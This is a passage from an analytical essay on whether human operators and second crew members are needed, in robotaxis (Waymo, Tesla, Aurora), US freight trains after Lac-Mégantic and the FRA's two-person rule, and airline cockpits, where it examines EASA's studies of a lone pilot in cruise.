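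| Uber from autumn 2017 until the crash | 1 | Does both jobs, from inside the car |
| China's former requirement | About 3 | Acts as a remote safety operator |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43, of which perhaps 17 are moving | Answers requests from the software |

The Chinese figure comes from Human Progress, an advocacy site, which says that regulators have since loosened the requirement. The site takes Waymo's ratio as proof that the software handles the vast majority of driving situations on its own. That is fair, since 70 people could not be driving 1,200 cars. But a high ratio shows only that the cars rarely request help. In October 2026 NHTSA began to review a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which alleges, based on three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. If the allegation is right, a car would not request help when it made this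 kind of error, but a person on board could notice it.

Remote agents can also introduce errors. The companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information. A car requests help when its software has low confidence in what to do, and the software may also be least able to detect bad advice in those situations.

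Another weakness of sharing agents among many cars is that all the cars may need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm this. Waymo later said that a surge in requests had created a backlog, and that delayed cars had added to the congestion. With an operator in each car, there would have been no queue for help. Staffing that is ample on an average day may therefore be inadequate in a citywide emergency, and an average ratio of cars to agents does not show this.

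Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, and his office announced in March that he was drafting legislation on where agents may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is allowed and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting rule would probably be the most useful. Regulators could judge how much each company's cars still depend on people if they knew how often agents intervene and how often those agents are wrong.

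### Aurora's observer

The self-driving truck developer Aurora began commercial driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. There had been no accident, but within weeks the trucks' manufacturer, PACCAR, asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat because the trucks contained certain prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but maintained that the trucks could operate safely without one.

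The software remained responsible for the whole trip, including pulling over if something went wrong. Aurora kept observers on board as it added night driving and a route between Fort Worth and El Paso. It planned to start running trucks from another manufacturer, International, without observers in 2026.

Restoring the observer's post was easy because the trucks still had a seat, a steering wheel and pedals. The purpose of the post is less clear. An observer who would take over in an emergency provides some protection but makes the trips weaker evidence that the truck can drive alone, while one who would never take over adds little safety for the salary. A company in this position should state which kind of observer it has hired.

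### Is a car safer without an inattentive operator?

Companies that remove operators argue that a mature system is safer without a bored human who might miss a real danger or react badly to an imagined one. Uber's experience gives this some support. Its car braked less than it could have because the designers assumed an alert person was on board. In an earlier crash, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, although that may have been better than a head-on collision.

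Waymo's record shows that its driverless cars are safer than human drivers. To show that they are also safer than the same cars with an operator, Waymo would have to compare the two using the same software on the same roads. Even a perfect operator could prevent only the crashes that driverless cars now have, so their crash record puts an upper limit on the harm an operator could prevent.

For Waymo that limit is low. At its past crash rate, driving 4 million miles a week would lead to about two crashes a year that cause serious injury or death. Putting an operator in each of 1,200 moving cars would cost more than $300 million a year at $30 an hour. Even if the operators prevented every serious crash, including those caused by other drivers, that would be more than $130 million per crash. They might also prevent some of the roughly 140 crashes a year with any reported injury, but even preventing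 all of them would cost more than $2 million per crash, and most of those injuries are less serious. Almost any other road safety measure would be a better use of the money.

Tesla cannot yet make the same argument. At the serious-crash rate Waymo expects from human drivers, a fleet would have about a 65% chance of driving 2 million miles without a serious crash. A record of no serious crashes over that distance would therefore be weak evidence that Tesla's driverless cars are as safe as human drivers, let alone as safe as Waymo's.

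Tesla also claims that Full Self-Driving, the system it sells to car owners, is safer than human driving. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) in June, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla had compared different kinds of crash and had compared new cars with the entire US fleet. Owners must supervise the system at all times, so even a fair comparison would mostly show how safe the software is with a person watching it. To judge the robotaxis, regulators would need to know how often monitors had to step in before Tesla removed them, and how often remote staff step in now, a figure Tesla refused to give Markey.

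## Freight trains: who must prove that one person is enough

Regulators could learn a lot about robotaxis by counting how often people have to step in, but the dispute over US freight train crews has lasted more than a decade without data that could settle it. So far neither side has been able to prove its case, so the outcome has depended on which side has to. The second person stays on the train if railroads must prove that one person is as safe as two, but railroads may cut the post if regulators or unions must prove that one person is less safe.

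### From five people to two

US trains typically had crews of about five in the 1960s and two in the 1990s. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit attributed the decline to new technology in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the latest ruling in the dispute.

The fireman's post was one of those that disappeared. Firemen tended the boilers of steam locomotives, and railroads kept employing them after switching to diesels, which had no fire to tend. Railroads called this featherbedding, or paying for unneeded jobs. The unions replied that the fireman was also a lookout and could act if the engineer collapsed. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to arbitrators, who allowed railroads to phase out most firemen's jobs on freight trains.

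Some states had "full-crew" laws that set a minimum number of people per train. Railroads convinced a federal court that the Arkansas laws did little for safety, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1968. The evidence conflicted, and the justices thought legislators should decide.

Opponents make the same charge of featherbedding today. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* says the government issued its current two-person rule "under the guise of safety" after Congress refused to set a minimum crew size. The unions do have jobs to protect. BLET, which represents locomotive engineers, wants Congress to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor on each train, because a rule that sets only the number of crew members does not protect either profession. But a trained conductor is also likely to be more useful in an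 emergency than an untrained second person.

Railroads have an equally obvious interest in saving a salary on every train. Neither side's motives are evidence of whether the second crew member prevents accidents. The history of the fireman is a good reason to ask what each crew member still does.

### The engineer, the conductor and their electronic substitutes

Most US trains now have an engineer and a conductor. The engineer drives, and the conductor leads the crew, manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical and other unexpected problems.

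Two devices take over part of the second person's job. One, the alerter, monitors whether the engineer is using the controls. If it detects no activity for a set time, it sounds and flashes alarms, and if the engineer still does not respond, it stops the train. It can therefore replace a partner in noticing that the engineer has collapsed, but it cannot detect a mistake by an engineer who is awake.

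Positive train control, a system of automatic braking, guards against some of those mistakes. It is designed to prevent trains from colliding, derailing from excessive speed, entering a work zone or running through a switch left in the wrong position. It may catch these errors better than a conductor, who sits in the same cab as the engineer, works the same shift and can misread the same signal. But it sometimes fails or goes out of service, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, identified eight safety functions of a conductor that positive train control does not perform.

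Much of the conductor's remaining work is outside the cab, such as setting hand brakes and inspecting faulty cars. Some US freight trains are now nearly three miles long, so walking to the last car can take an hour. A lone engineer who has to make that walk leaves nobody at the controls. People who wrote to the FRA also described conductors separating stopped trains to open road crossings, in one case for an ambulance.

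A former engineer told the regulator about a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child's attention. Railroads could put conductors in road vehicles and have each one serve several trains, much as Waymo's remote staff serve many cars. A conductor in a road vehicle could not have helped that child, and could set brakes or open a crossing only after driving to the train.

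### The Lac-Mégantic disaster

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) train for the night on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. The train had 72 tank cars of crude oil. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes what happened next.

The engineer set seven hand brakes and left on the locomotives' air brakes, which needed a running engine to keep up their pressure. An engineer should test whether hand brakes will hold a train by releasing the air brakes and trying to move it. He tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show that the hand brakes were too weak.

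The lead locomotive had been running badly and was now producing thick smoke. The engineer told a traffic controller in Maine, and they agreed to leave it running until morning. A taxi driver who came to take the engineer to his hotel noticed oil landing on the windshield and asked whether it was right to leave the locomotive like that. The engineer said he had told the company.

Ten minutes after the taxi arrived, someone reported a fire on the train. Firefighters shut down the engine, following the railway's instructions. MMA could not reach anyone with experience of locomotives, so it sent a track foreman. Nobody started another engine, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. At about 1 a.m. the train began to roll towards Lac-Mégantic, 7.2 miles away. It reached 65 mph before 63 tank cars derailed near the town centre. The oil caught fire and exploded, killing 47 people and destroying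 40 buildings.

MMA introduced one-person trains without having to prove to a regulator that they were safe. Canada had no specific rules for such trains, and railways did not need Transport Canada, the federal regulator, to approve their plans. The law left each railway to assess the risks of major changes. In its *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014), the Board found that MMA had not thoroughly identified and managed the risks of significant changes to its operations. It also found that Transport Canada had known about such changes but had not supervised the company adequately.

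The Board listed 18 causes and contributing factors, and crew size was not among them. It could not determine whether working alone had contributed to the poor use of the brakes or to the decision to leave the locomotive running. But it warned that one-person trains would be less safe than trains with larger crews if railways failed to identify the risks and compensate for them.

Some evidence suggests a conductor would have helped. On a two-person crew, the conductor decided how many hand brakes were needed, and both people were responsible for securing the train. The Board surveyed MMA's crews and found that two-person crews consistently set at least the company's minimum number of hand brakes at Nantes, while some people working alone admitted setting fewer. On the night of the disaster, another lone engineer had parked a train nearby with 5 hand brakes set when the minimum was 11.

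But a conductor who knew the minimum number of hand brakes and set exactly that many would probably not have prevented the disaster. When the oil train began to move, its seven hand brakes were supplying only about a third of its braking force. If every brake held equally well, the engineer would have needed about 21. MMA required only 11 on the other train, which had more cars. A conductor who insisted on a proper brake test might have prevented the disaster, but some of MMA's engineers routinely skipped part of that test.

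The controller in Maine also took part in the decision to leave the smoking locomotive running, and the taxi driver had questioned it. A conductor standing beside the locomotive might have been more persuasive, or might have trusted the engineer, who had worked on railways since 1980.

A conductor would also have left for the night, so nobody would have been on the train when the fire started. Until June 2012, a fresh crew usually took over this train as soon as it arrived. MMA then added oil trains and changed its schedule, after which it regularly left trains unattended at Nantes, often for six hours or more. The schedule change may have mattered more than the cut from two crew members to one.

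### Changes in the burden of proof

The US rail regulator, the FRA, began considering a minimum crew size a month after Lac-Mégantic. An advisory committee of interested parties failed to agree, and the FRA and the courts have since assigned the burden of proof in different ways.

| Year | Decision | Who had to prove what, in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The FRA proposes a two-person minimum with exceptions | Some railroads would have to show that a new one-person operation was safe |
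| 2019 | The FRA drops the proposal and tries to block state crew laws | Supporters of a minimum must show that one-person crews are less safe |
| 2021 | A federal appeals court strikes down the 2019 order | The FRA must justify overriding the states |
| 2024 | The FRA adopts a two-person minimum with exceptions | Large railroads must show that one person is as safe as two |
| 2026 | Another appeals court upholds the 2024 rule | Railroads must show that the FRA acted unreasonably |

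In 2016 the FRA admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It based its case on six research reports and two accidents, Lac-Mégantic and a collision at Casselton, North Dakota. At Casselton, an oil train hit a derailed grain train, and crew members helped stop the fire from getting worse. The FRA argued that a lone engineer could not have done as much. But one train had a crew of two and the other had a crew of three, so the accident provided no direct evidence about one-person crews.

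The FRA withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not establish that one-person trains were less safe. It now called the connection between crew size and the two accidents "tangential at best", and thought that a railroad with a good emergency plan could have responded just as well at Casselton with one person on the train. It also worried that a minimum crew size would hold back automation, which could reduce human error. The FRA had gained little new evidence in those three years, but it now treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to set a minimum.

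The 2019 order dropped the proposal and also tried to stop states from requiring two-person crews. A federal appeals court in San Francisco struck down the order in 2021. According to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*, the judges held that the FRA had not given the public a proper chance to comment on what amounted to a nationwide rule allowing one-person crews. Two of the three judges also found the agency's reasons inadequate. The Association of American Railroads, which represents the largest railroads, called the decision a return to "20th century staffing rules" and complained that the government was promoting automation on highways at the same time.

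The court's position was more consistent than the railroads claimed. If nobody knows whether one person is as safe as two, a regulator can reasonably decline to require two, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to forbid a state from being more cautious.

### The 2024 rule

The FRA proposed a minimum crew size again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. This shows strong support among people who cared enough to write, but it isn't evidence that two-person crews have fewer accidents.

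The final rule took effect in June 2024 and generally requires at least two people on a train. The largest freight railroads need the FRA's approval for any one-person operation the rule covers. Smaller railroads that had run one-person trains for at least two years may continue, even with hazardous cargo, if they notify the FRA and follow certain safety rules. Smaller railroads may also start new one-person operations without approval if the trains carry no hazardous cargo. One-person freight trains must have an alerter, including those that never exceed 25 mph, which were previously exempt.

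To get approval, a railroad must show that its plan is "as safe or safer" than using two people. It has to supply information on 15 topics, identify the hazards of removing the second person, estimate the risk from each, and explain how it will reduce that risk. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the Federal Railroad Administration normally decides within 120 days of receiving the application. The agency also requires annual safety reports from railroads it approves.

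Under the draft, a plan only had to be "consistent with railroad safety". The final standard is clearer, but possibly harder to meet. Railroads told the court that it was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The judges replied that the railroads had offered no support for this claim.

Serious accidents are so rare that accident records alone can hardly meet the standard. But the rule requires a risk assessment, in which a railroad can count the benefits of other safety measures, such as installing fault detectors along the line and stationing a conductor nearby. The FRA would have to judge whether these measures made up for the missing crew member, and reasonable experts could disagree.

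The standard does not let a railroad accept a slight increase in risk in return for a large saving, even if the money could save more lives elsewhere, such as by making road crossings safer. This strictness is easier to defend because the rule would not require the railroad to spend the savings on safety.

### The Eleventh Circuit's decision

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it 2–1 on 11 August 2026. The law requires the government to issue rail safety rules "as necessary". The railroads argued that this phrase allowed only rules essential to safety, so the FRA would have no power to act on weak evidence. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, read the phrase as letting the FRA decide when a rule is needed.

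The majority then asked whether the FRA had used that power reasonably, and accepted four grounds for the rule:

- Freight trains were getting longer, and accidents caused by human error were becoming more frequent.
- Research on how engineers and conductors work together had raised concerns about working alone.
- Positive train control was still new and sometimes failed.
- Railway workers and others had described cases in which a second person prevented harm.

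None of this was statistical proof, but the majority said the FRA did not need any, because requiring it would mean waiting for a substantial number of one-person trains to crash. The majority quoted a 2009 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." It also noted that the railroads had no evidence that crew size made no difference.

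Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, arguing that the FRA had reversed its 2019 position using largely the same evidence, without explaining why research it had found inadequate was now sufficient. The FRA cited a study using data from 2008 to 2017 as evidence that trains had grown longer, and it based its concerns about new technology on a 2009 report. It also never connected the rise in human error to the number of people on the train.

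Branch could have made her last point more strongly. The share of train accidents caused solely by human factors rose from 38.5% in 2013 to 45.6% in 2022, but the largest railroads run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so many of the mistakes behind that rise must have happened on trains that already had a second person. The rise might mean that the work had become harder and that removing someone would be dangerous, or it might equally mean that the second person was catching fewer mistakes than the FRA assumed.

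The majority was still entitled to uphold the rule. Judges in such cases decide whether a regulator's reasoning was acceptable, and they defer to its predictions. The FRA had plausible reasons to expect harm, and the railroads had little evidence to the contrary. But the ruling does not establish that two-person trains are safer, and a future FRA might lawfully reach a different conclusion from the same research if it explained its reasoning properly.

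### The missing labour costs

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for alerters, applications and other paperwork. The estimate left out the wages of conductors whom railroads would otherwise have cut. In *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule*, Chiem (2024) reported that the companies expected labour costs to surge. The government replied that the companies had exaggerated the burden.

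The omission is hard to justify. If the rule preserved only 100 conductor jobs that railroads would otherwise have cut, and each job cost $100,000 a year, the ten-year cost would be about $70 million at the discount rate the FRA used. That is more than ten times the FRA's estimate for the whole rule.

The FRA answered that railroads could avoid this cost by getting approval for one-person trains or by using the exceptions. The majority accepted this and pointed out that the railroads had produced no good estimate of their own. But as Branch noted, the FRA's lawyer told the court that the agency expected two people to remain the general rule. If so, the agency should have expected railroads to keep paying most of those conductors.

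Including the wages might not have changed the decision, because the FRA lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits. In an honest account, the FRA would have said that the rule could cost a great deal and might prevent a rare disaster, but that the agency could not calculate whether the benefit justified the cost.

### Comparisons between one and two

The Association of American Railroads paid the consulting firm Oliver Wyman to do the best-known comparative study. It found no concrete evidence that two-person trains were safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. The FRA's administrator cited the study in 2019 when he withdrew the first proposal. The association had an interest in the result, but even an independent study of such rare accidents could easily have missed a real difference.

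Most American experience with one-person trains comes from smaller companies, so it is also a poor guide to what the largest railroads might do. A good record on a short local line is weak evidence that one person is enough on a train nearly three miles long.

Supporters of one-person crews often point to Europe, where a single driver commonly runs a freight train. This is good evidence that one person can routinely drive such trains, particularly on lines with automatic protection against missed signals, but weaker evidence about the conductor's work outside the cab. The European Union's standard for its main freight routes is a train of 740 metres, less than half a mile, which a driver can walk in about ten minutes. Help is also likely to be closer on Europe's denser network than on a remote line in Montana.

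The 2024 rule may keep better evidence from being gathered. If the FRA rarely approves one-person operation on large railroads, nobody will learn how safe it is there, and the next application will face the same lack of data. The FRA could help fill this gap by encouraging trials in which the conductor stays on board but leaves as much as possible to the engineer. Observers could record every time the engineer needed help, how quickly it was needed, and whether someone in a road vehicle could have provided it.

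The rule stands for now. The railroads' trade associations said after the decision that they were considering their options, and the National Taxpayers Union expected them to ask all the judges of the Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case before going to the Supreme Court. The Trump administration defended the rule in court, although Trump's first administration had abandoned the earlier proposal. BLET thanked the president and asked Congress to write the two-person crew into law.

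## Airline cockpits: replacing a crew member's functions

In 1981, airlines wanted to remove the flight engineer, the third member of the cockpit crew. Many airlines already flew jets with two pilots, so the industry had much better evidence than US railroads, which have had little chance to learn how one-person crews perform on their longest trains. Manufacturers redesigned the cockpit before the engineer left, and flying has become much safer since. Some manufacturers now want to leave one pilot alone at the controls for part of a long flight, but a European study published in 2025 could not show that this would be as safe as having two.

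### The end of the flight engineer

The big jets of the 1960s usually had a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer, who sat at a side panel and managed the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure. *The third man*, a history published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), dates the controversy over crew size to the years 1947 to 1981 (Komons, 1987).

Boeing designed its short-haul 737 for two pilots, but pilots' unions objected. United Airlines received its first 737 in 1968 and had to fly the plane with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The 737 had no engineer's panel, so United's third pilot had little to operate. Southwest and other airlines flew the same model with two pilots.

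The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a longer version of a jet that airlines had flown with two pilots since 1965. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union, argued that new jetliners needed a crew of three. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported that an agreement to appoint a presidential task force averted a walkout on 2 March 1981.

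The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) also considered Boeing's 757 and 767, which were not yet in service. The union was contesting the FAA's approval of the two-person DC-9-80, and the task force's chairman, John McLucas, had once run the FAA. The task force met pilots, engineers, airlines and union officials, and held public hearings. Its members also rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights, where they could watch two-person crews at work. In July 1981 they concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely.

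Boeing had already started building 767s with an engineer's station. According to FlightLogic's summary of a Leeham News article, it had to modify about 30 of them by rearranging the controls and installing new electronics, as well as taking out a seat.

Nearly all airliners designed since then have two-pilot cockpits, and a passenger's risk of dying on a flight has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s. Much of that decline came from better engines, training and collision warnings, so it doesn't prove that removing the flight engineer did no harm. But fatal accidents are now so rare that even a perfect flight engineer could prevent only a few.

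A third person can still help when a lot goes wrong at once. In 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas A380 after it left Singapore. The aircraft needs only two pilots, but five were in the cockpit, and they still took about 50 minutes to work through the failure messages. But extra people can all make the same mistake. In 1972 the three-man crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet, with a maintenance specialist also in the cockpit, became preoccupied with a faulty indicator light. Nobody noticed the aircraft was descending, and it crashed in the Everglades, killing about 100 people.

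### Why the removal worked

Manufacturers could list most of what a flight engineer did and find another way to do it.

| What the flight engineer did | What took over |
|---|---|
| Watched the engine, fuel, hydraulic and electrical instruments | Computers that alerted the pilots when something needed attention |
| Operated fuel pumps, generators and cabin pressure | Automatic controls, with the remaining switches within the pilots' reach |
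| Calculated fuel use and performance | A flight management computer |
| Worked through the checklist after a failure | One pilot, helped by displays that identified the failure, while the other flew |
| Noticed the pilots' mistakes | The pilots themselves, checking each other |

Only the last of these functions had no new substitute, but the two pilots already checked each other before the engineer left. Each could also fly the aircraft alone if the other collapsed. Removing one of the pilots is a bigger step, because it leaves nobody to check the remaining pilot or to take over if that pilot collapses.

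### The proposal to leave one pilot alone in cruise

Airlines usually put three or four pilots on their longest flights so they can take turns resting. Under extended minimum crew operations, such a flight would have only two pilots, and each would sleep for part of the cruise while the other flew alone. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing.

European guidance already lets one pilot fly alone while the other naps in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then takes 20 minutes to wake up. The new proposal would extend the time alone to about two and a half hours and make it a planned part of the flight.

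Airbus has promoted smaller cockpit crews for long-haul flights, and Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with it on a system for the A350. Supporters argue that modern aircraft already automate most of the work in cruise, and that pilots may land more safely if they have slept. Airlines would also save money by using two pilots instead of three. Another argument is pilot supply. Boeing forecast in 2025 that airlines would need about 660,000 new pilots over 20 years, though Boeing sells aircraft and benefits if airlines expect to grow.

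The savings depend on the rules about how long pilots may work. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) assumed that these limits would stay the same and found almost no savings, only the cost of new equipment, procedures and training. Airlines would benefit if regulators let a two-pilot crew work longer on the grounds that each pilot could sleep during the flight. But a flight that relied on this sleep might have to divert if something interrupted it, so a pilot who needed help while flying alone would have a strong reason not to wake the other.

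Pilots' unions oppose the idea. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* attributes the push for smaller crews to a wish to cut costs. The union says that two pilots communicate by gestures as well as words, watch each other for errors, and can take over at once if a colleague falls ill. Its white paper, *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), adds that pilots learn from flying together. ALPA has an obvious interest in its members' jobs, and the task force rejected its case for a third crew member in 1981, but it may still be right about the second pilot, whose work is much harder to automate.

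### The simulator experiments

The EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of the proposal from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers listed the situations a crew may face in flight, from bad weather to an engine fire, and asked what would change if one pilot was resting. They used earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They also consulted both sides of the dispute, including Airbus, Embraer, Dassault, the airlines' trade association and two pilots' federations (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*).

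In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine two-pilot crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot flew alone until something went wrong. In one scenario, a passenger became ill, recovered and then had a heart attack. In the other, two of the aircraft's hydraulic systems failed, the second just as the captain returned.

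Most pilots found the medical emergency manageable. Their median rating for mental demand was 3 out of 10 while they were alone and during the captain's recovery period. It rose to 7.9 with the hydraulic failures, and two pilots gave the maximum of 10. One accidentally switched off the autopilot, which he blamed on his workload, and switched it back on after a warning sounded.

The lone pilots also had to decide when to call for help. In the medical scenario, four of the nine called the captain back after the cabin crew's first or second report, and the other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. One of those five chose to divert to Lisbon but had overlooked that the airport was closed. He found the mistake when he explained his plan to the captain.

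In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover, and in four of those the crew later changed the choice. These changes show how often a second opinion made a difference, though they did not necessarily correct errors, since the new airport may simply have had better weather or a longer runway.

The captains were supposed to spend 15 minutes recovering before they did any work or joined in decisions. They broke this rule in 11 of the 18 runs. They had not slept, so they had little to recover from. But several pilots said that a fixed recovery time felt artificial and would not be feasible in real operations.

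A separate experiment let the resting pilot sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested five crews in an A320 simulator. The ten pilots arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average. From 6:30 the captain flew alone while the copilot slept in the cockpit seat. Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours, and their copilots slept for 99 minutes on average. The researchers interrupted the other three crews after 67 minutes with news that their destination had closed, and simulated an engine fire three minutes later.

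The interrupted crews did the urgent steps about as quickly as the crews who had been given time to wake up. They released the second fire extinguisher after 2.0 minutes on average, compared with 1.8. But one of the three woken copilots judged himself unfit to act, so his captain dealt with the fire alone and had to check his own work.

The captains may have been in worse condition than the copilots they woke. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment did not allow caffeine or snacks, which would normally have helped them stay awake. One captain warned that after a long period alone, the pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken up.

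Neither experiment included crews who flew the same scenario with both pilots at the controls throughout, so it is unknown how much worse the lone pilots did. The samples were also tiny. Fischer and colleagues wanted ten crews but recruited only five in ten months, partly because the subject was so politically sensitive. Pilots who believe a study could lead to job cuts also have a reason to rate their fatigue highly, although the mistakes in the A350 simulator did not depend on anyone's ratings.

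### What the sleeping pilot cannot do

A pilot can collapse at any time, and a colleague in the next seat will usually notice. In a 1971 experiment, pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and their colleagues took a minute and a half on average to detect it. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that could match a human colleague at this task. Cameras and heart monitors miss some signs, and a button the pilot must press regularly, like the alerter on a train, can't detect confusion. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that may be too late, and most cargo flights have no flight attendants.

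Pilots get tired much more often than they collapse. In the survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and many answers probably described exhaustion. Automation complacency adds to the problem because the lone pilot must watch a reliable autopilot for hours with nobody to talk to.

Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a crew of two. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery poorly. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

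Nobody would cross-check the lone pilot either. Software can catch some predictable errors, such as shutting down the wrong engine, but the researchers found no system that could check every decision. A pilot who rechecks a plan alone may repeat the original mistake, as the man who chose Lisbon might have done.

Toilet breaks are another problem. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average, and some medical conditions make the need more frequent and less predictable. A pilot who cannot wait must wake a colleague, who will be half asleep and not yet fit to fly while the first pilot is out of the cockpit. Pilots in the A320 experiment thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue. Shortening the time each pilot spends alone at the controls would help, but it would also leave less time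 to sleep.

### What EASA concluded

EASA concluded that, with current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research, equal safety with a lone pilot in cruise "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is weaker than concluding that a lone pilot is less safe. Like the "as safe or safer" test for US trains, it puts the burden of proof on those who want the smaller crew.

A study with 14 crews was too small to meet that burden. By the rule of three, 18 simulator runs without a crash are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate as high as one in six. Manufacturers also gave the researchers few details of the systems in development, so the study could not judge a cockpit built for one pilot in cruise. The result is good evidence against using the arrangement in today's aircraft, but much weaker evidence against using it in future ones.

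EASA now wants manufacturers to develop these systems and use them in normal two-pilot flights first. Its proposed "smart cockpit" would reduce workload, detect drowsiness and incapacitation, and protect against security threats. Introducing new equipment before reducing the crew worked when airlines removed the flight engineer. It also lets airlines test the equipment fairly by comparing what it detects with what the second pilot notices.

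### Flying with a single pilot

The trade press sometimes treats the two proposals as one. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* applied EASA's conclusion to single-pilot flight, but the arrangement tested in the simulators always had a second pilot on board. EASA covered flights with only one pilot separately, in Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (2025).

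A single pilot is already allowed to fly some small jets. NTSB accident data for the 1980s include 32 cases in which a pilot collapsed on a charter or other on-demand flight. Thirty-two people died, all of them on flights with one pilot. In the 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed safely every time. The danger today is smaller than this comparison suggests, because small aircraft of the 1980s had much less automation.

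Some small aircraft now have systems that can land them if the pilot is incapacitated. In December 2025 one of these systems made its first landing in a real emergency, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver. A system for airliners would need to work reliably at any point in the flight, including just after take-off, when a delay of seconds could be fatal.

The Australian figure of one incapacitation in 34,000 flights gives a rough idea of how often such a system might be needed. Airlines operate nearly 40 million flights a year. With one pilot on each instead of two, half as many pilots could fall ill, so there would be nearly 600 cases a year. Most would be stomach upsets, but if only one in 100 left the pilot unable to fly, automation or outside help would have to save about six aircraft a year.

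Ground staff could supervise several flights and help when needed, much as Waymo's remote agents do. But a robotaxi that loses its connection can usually stop, while an airliner has to keep flying until it can land. Giving every flight its own ground pilot would save nothing and make it harder for the two pilots to communicate. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that an airliner with one pilot would have to be able to fly almost entirely by itself. The pilot would be there mainly to make decisions when something unexpected happened, after hours with little to do.

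Werfelman (2018) describes a NASA study that compared several crew arrangements and found that pilots' ability to adapt was essential to recovering from abnormal situations, even when they flew alone. This is a strong argument for having a pilot on board, but it doesn't settle whether there should be two.

### The two-person rule after Germanwings

Airlines have also removed a cockpit safeguard they had introduced two years earlier. On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit for a break. The copilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later EASA recommended that airlines always keep at least two people in the cockpit. Usually this meant that a flight attendant came in whenever one of the pilots left.

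The attendant could not fly the aircraft but could open the door for the returning pilot, and their presence as a witness might deter someone from doing harm. The practice also created risks, because the cockpit door had to open more often or stay open longer, and any of the additional people in the cockpit might be dangerous. Sagan makes the same point about adding guards, who may turn out to be insider threats.

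In 2016 EASA changed its advice and let each airline decide whether to keep the rule after assessing its own risks, including how well it screened pilots and supported those with mental health problems. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. Lufthansa's review had concluded that the rule did not make flights safer. US airlines kept a similar practice, which they had adopted years before the crash.

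The German airlines' decision was reasonable, but their record since then is weak evidence for that. Pilots have deliberately crashed only a handful of airliners in the past 30 years, so many years without such a crash would be likely with or without the rule. The timing is easier to criticise, because EU rules requiring airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness and give them access to a support programme did not apply until 2021. An airline that stopped requiring a second person in the cockpit before it had such a programme removed a protection before its replacement was in place.

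Leaving one pilot alone in cruise would raise the same problem on a larger scale. The new proposal would leave a pilot alone for two and a half hours at a time, rather than the few minutes when a colleague steps out, and both pilots would know the schedule in advance.

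## Safety teams at AI developers and online platforms

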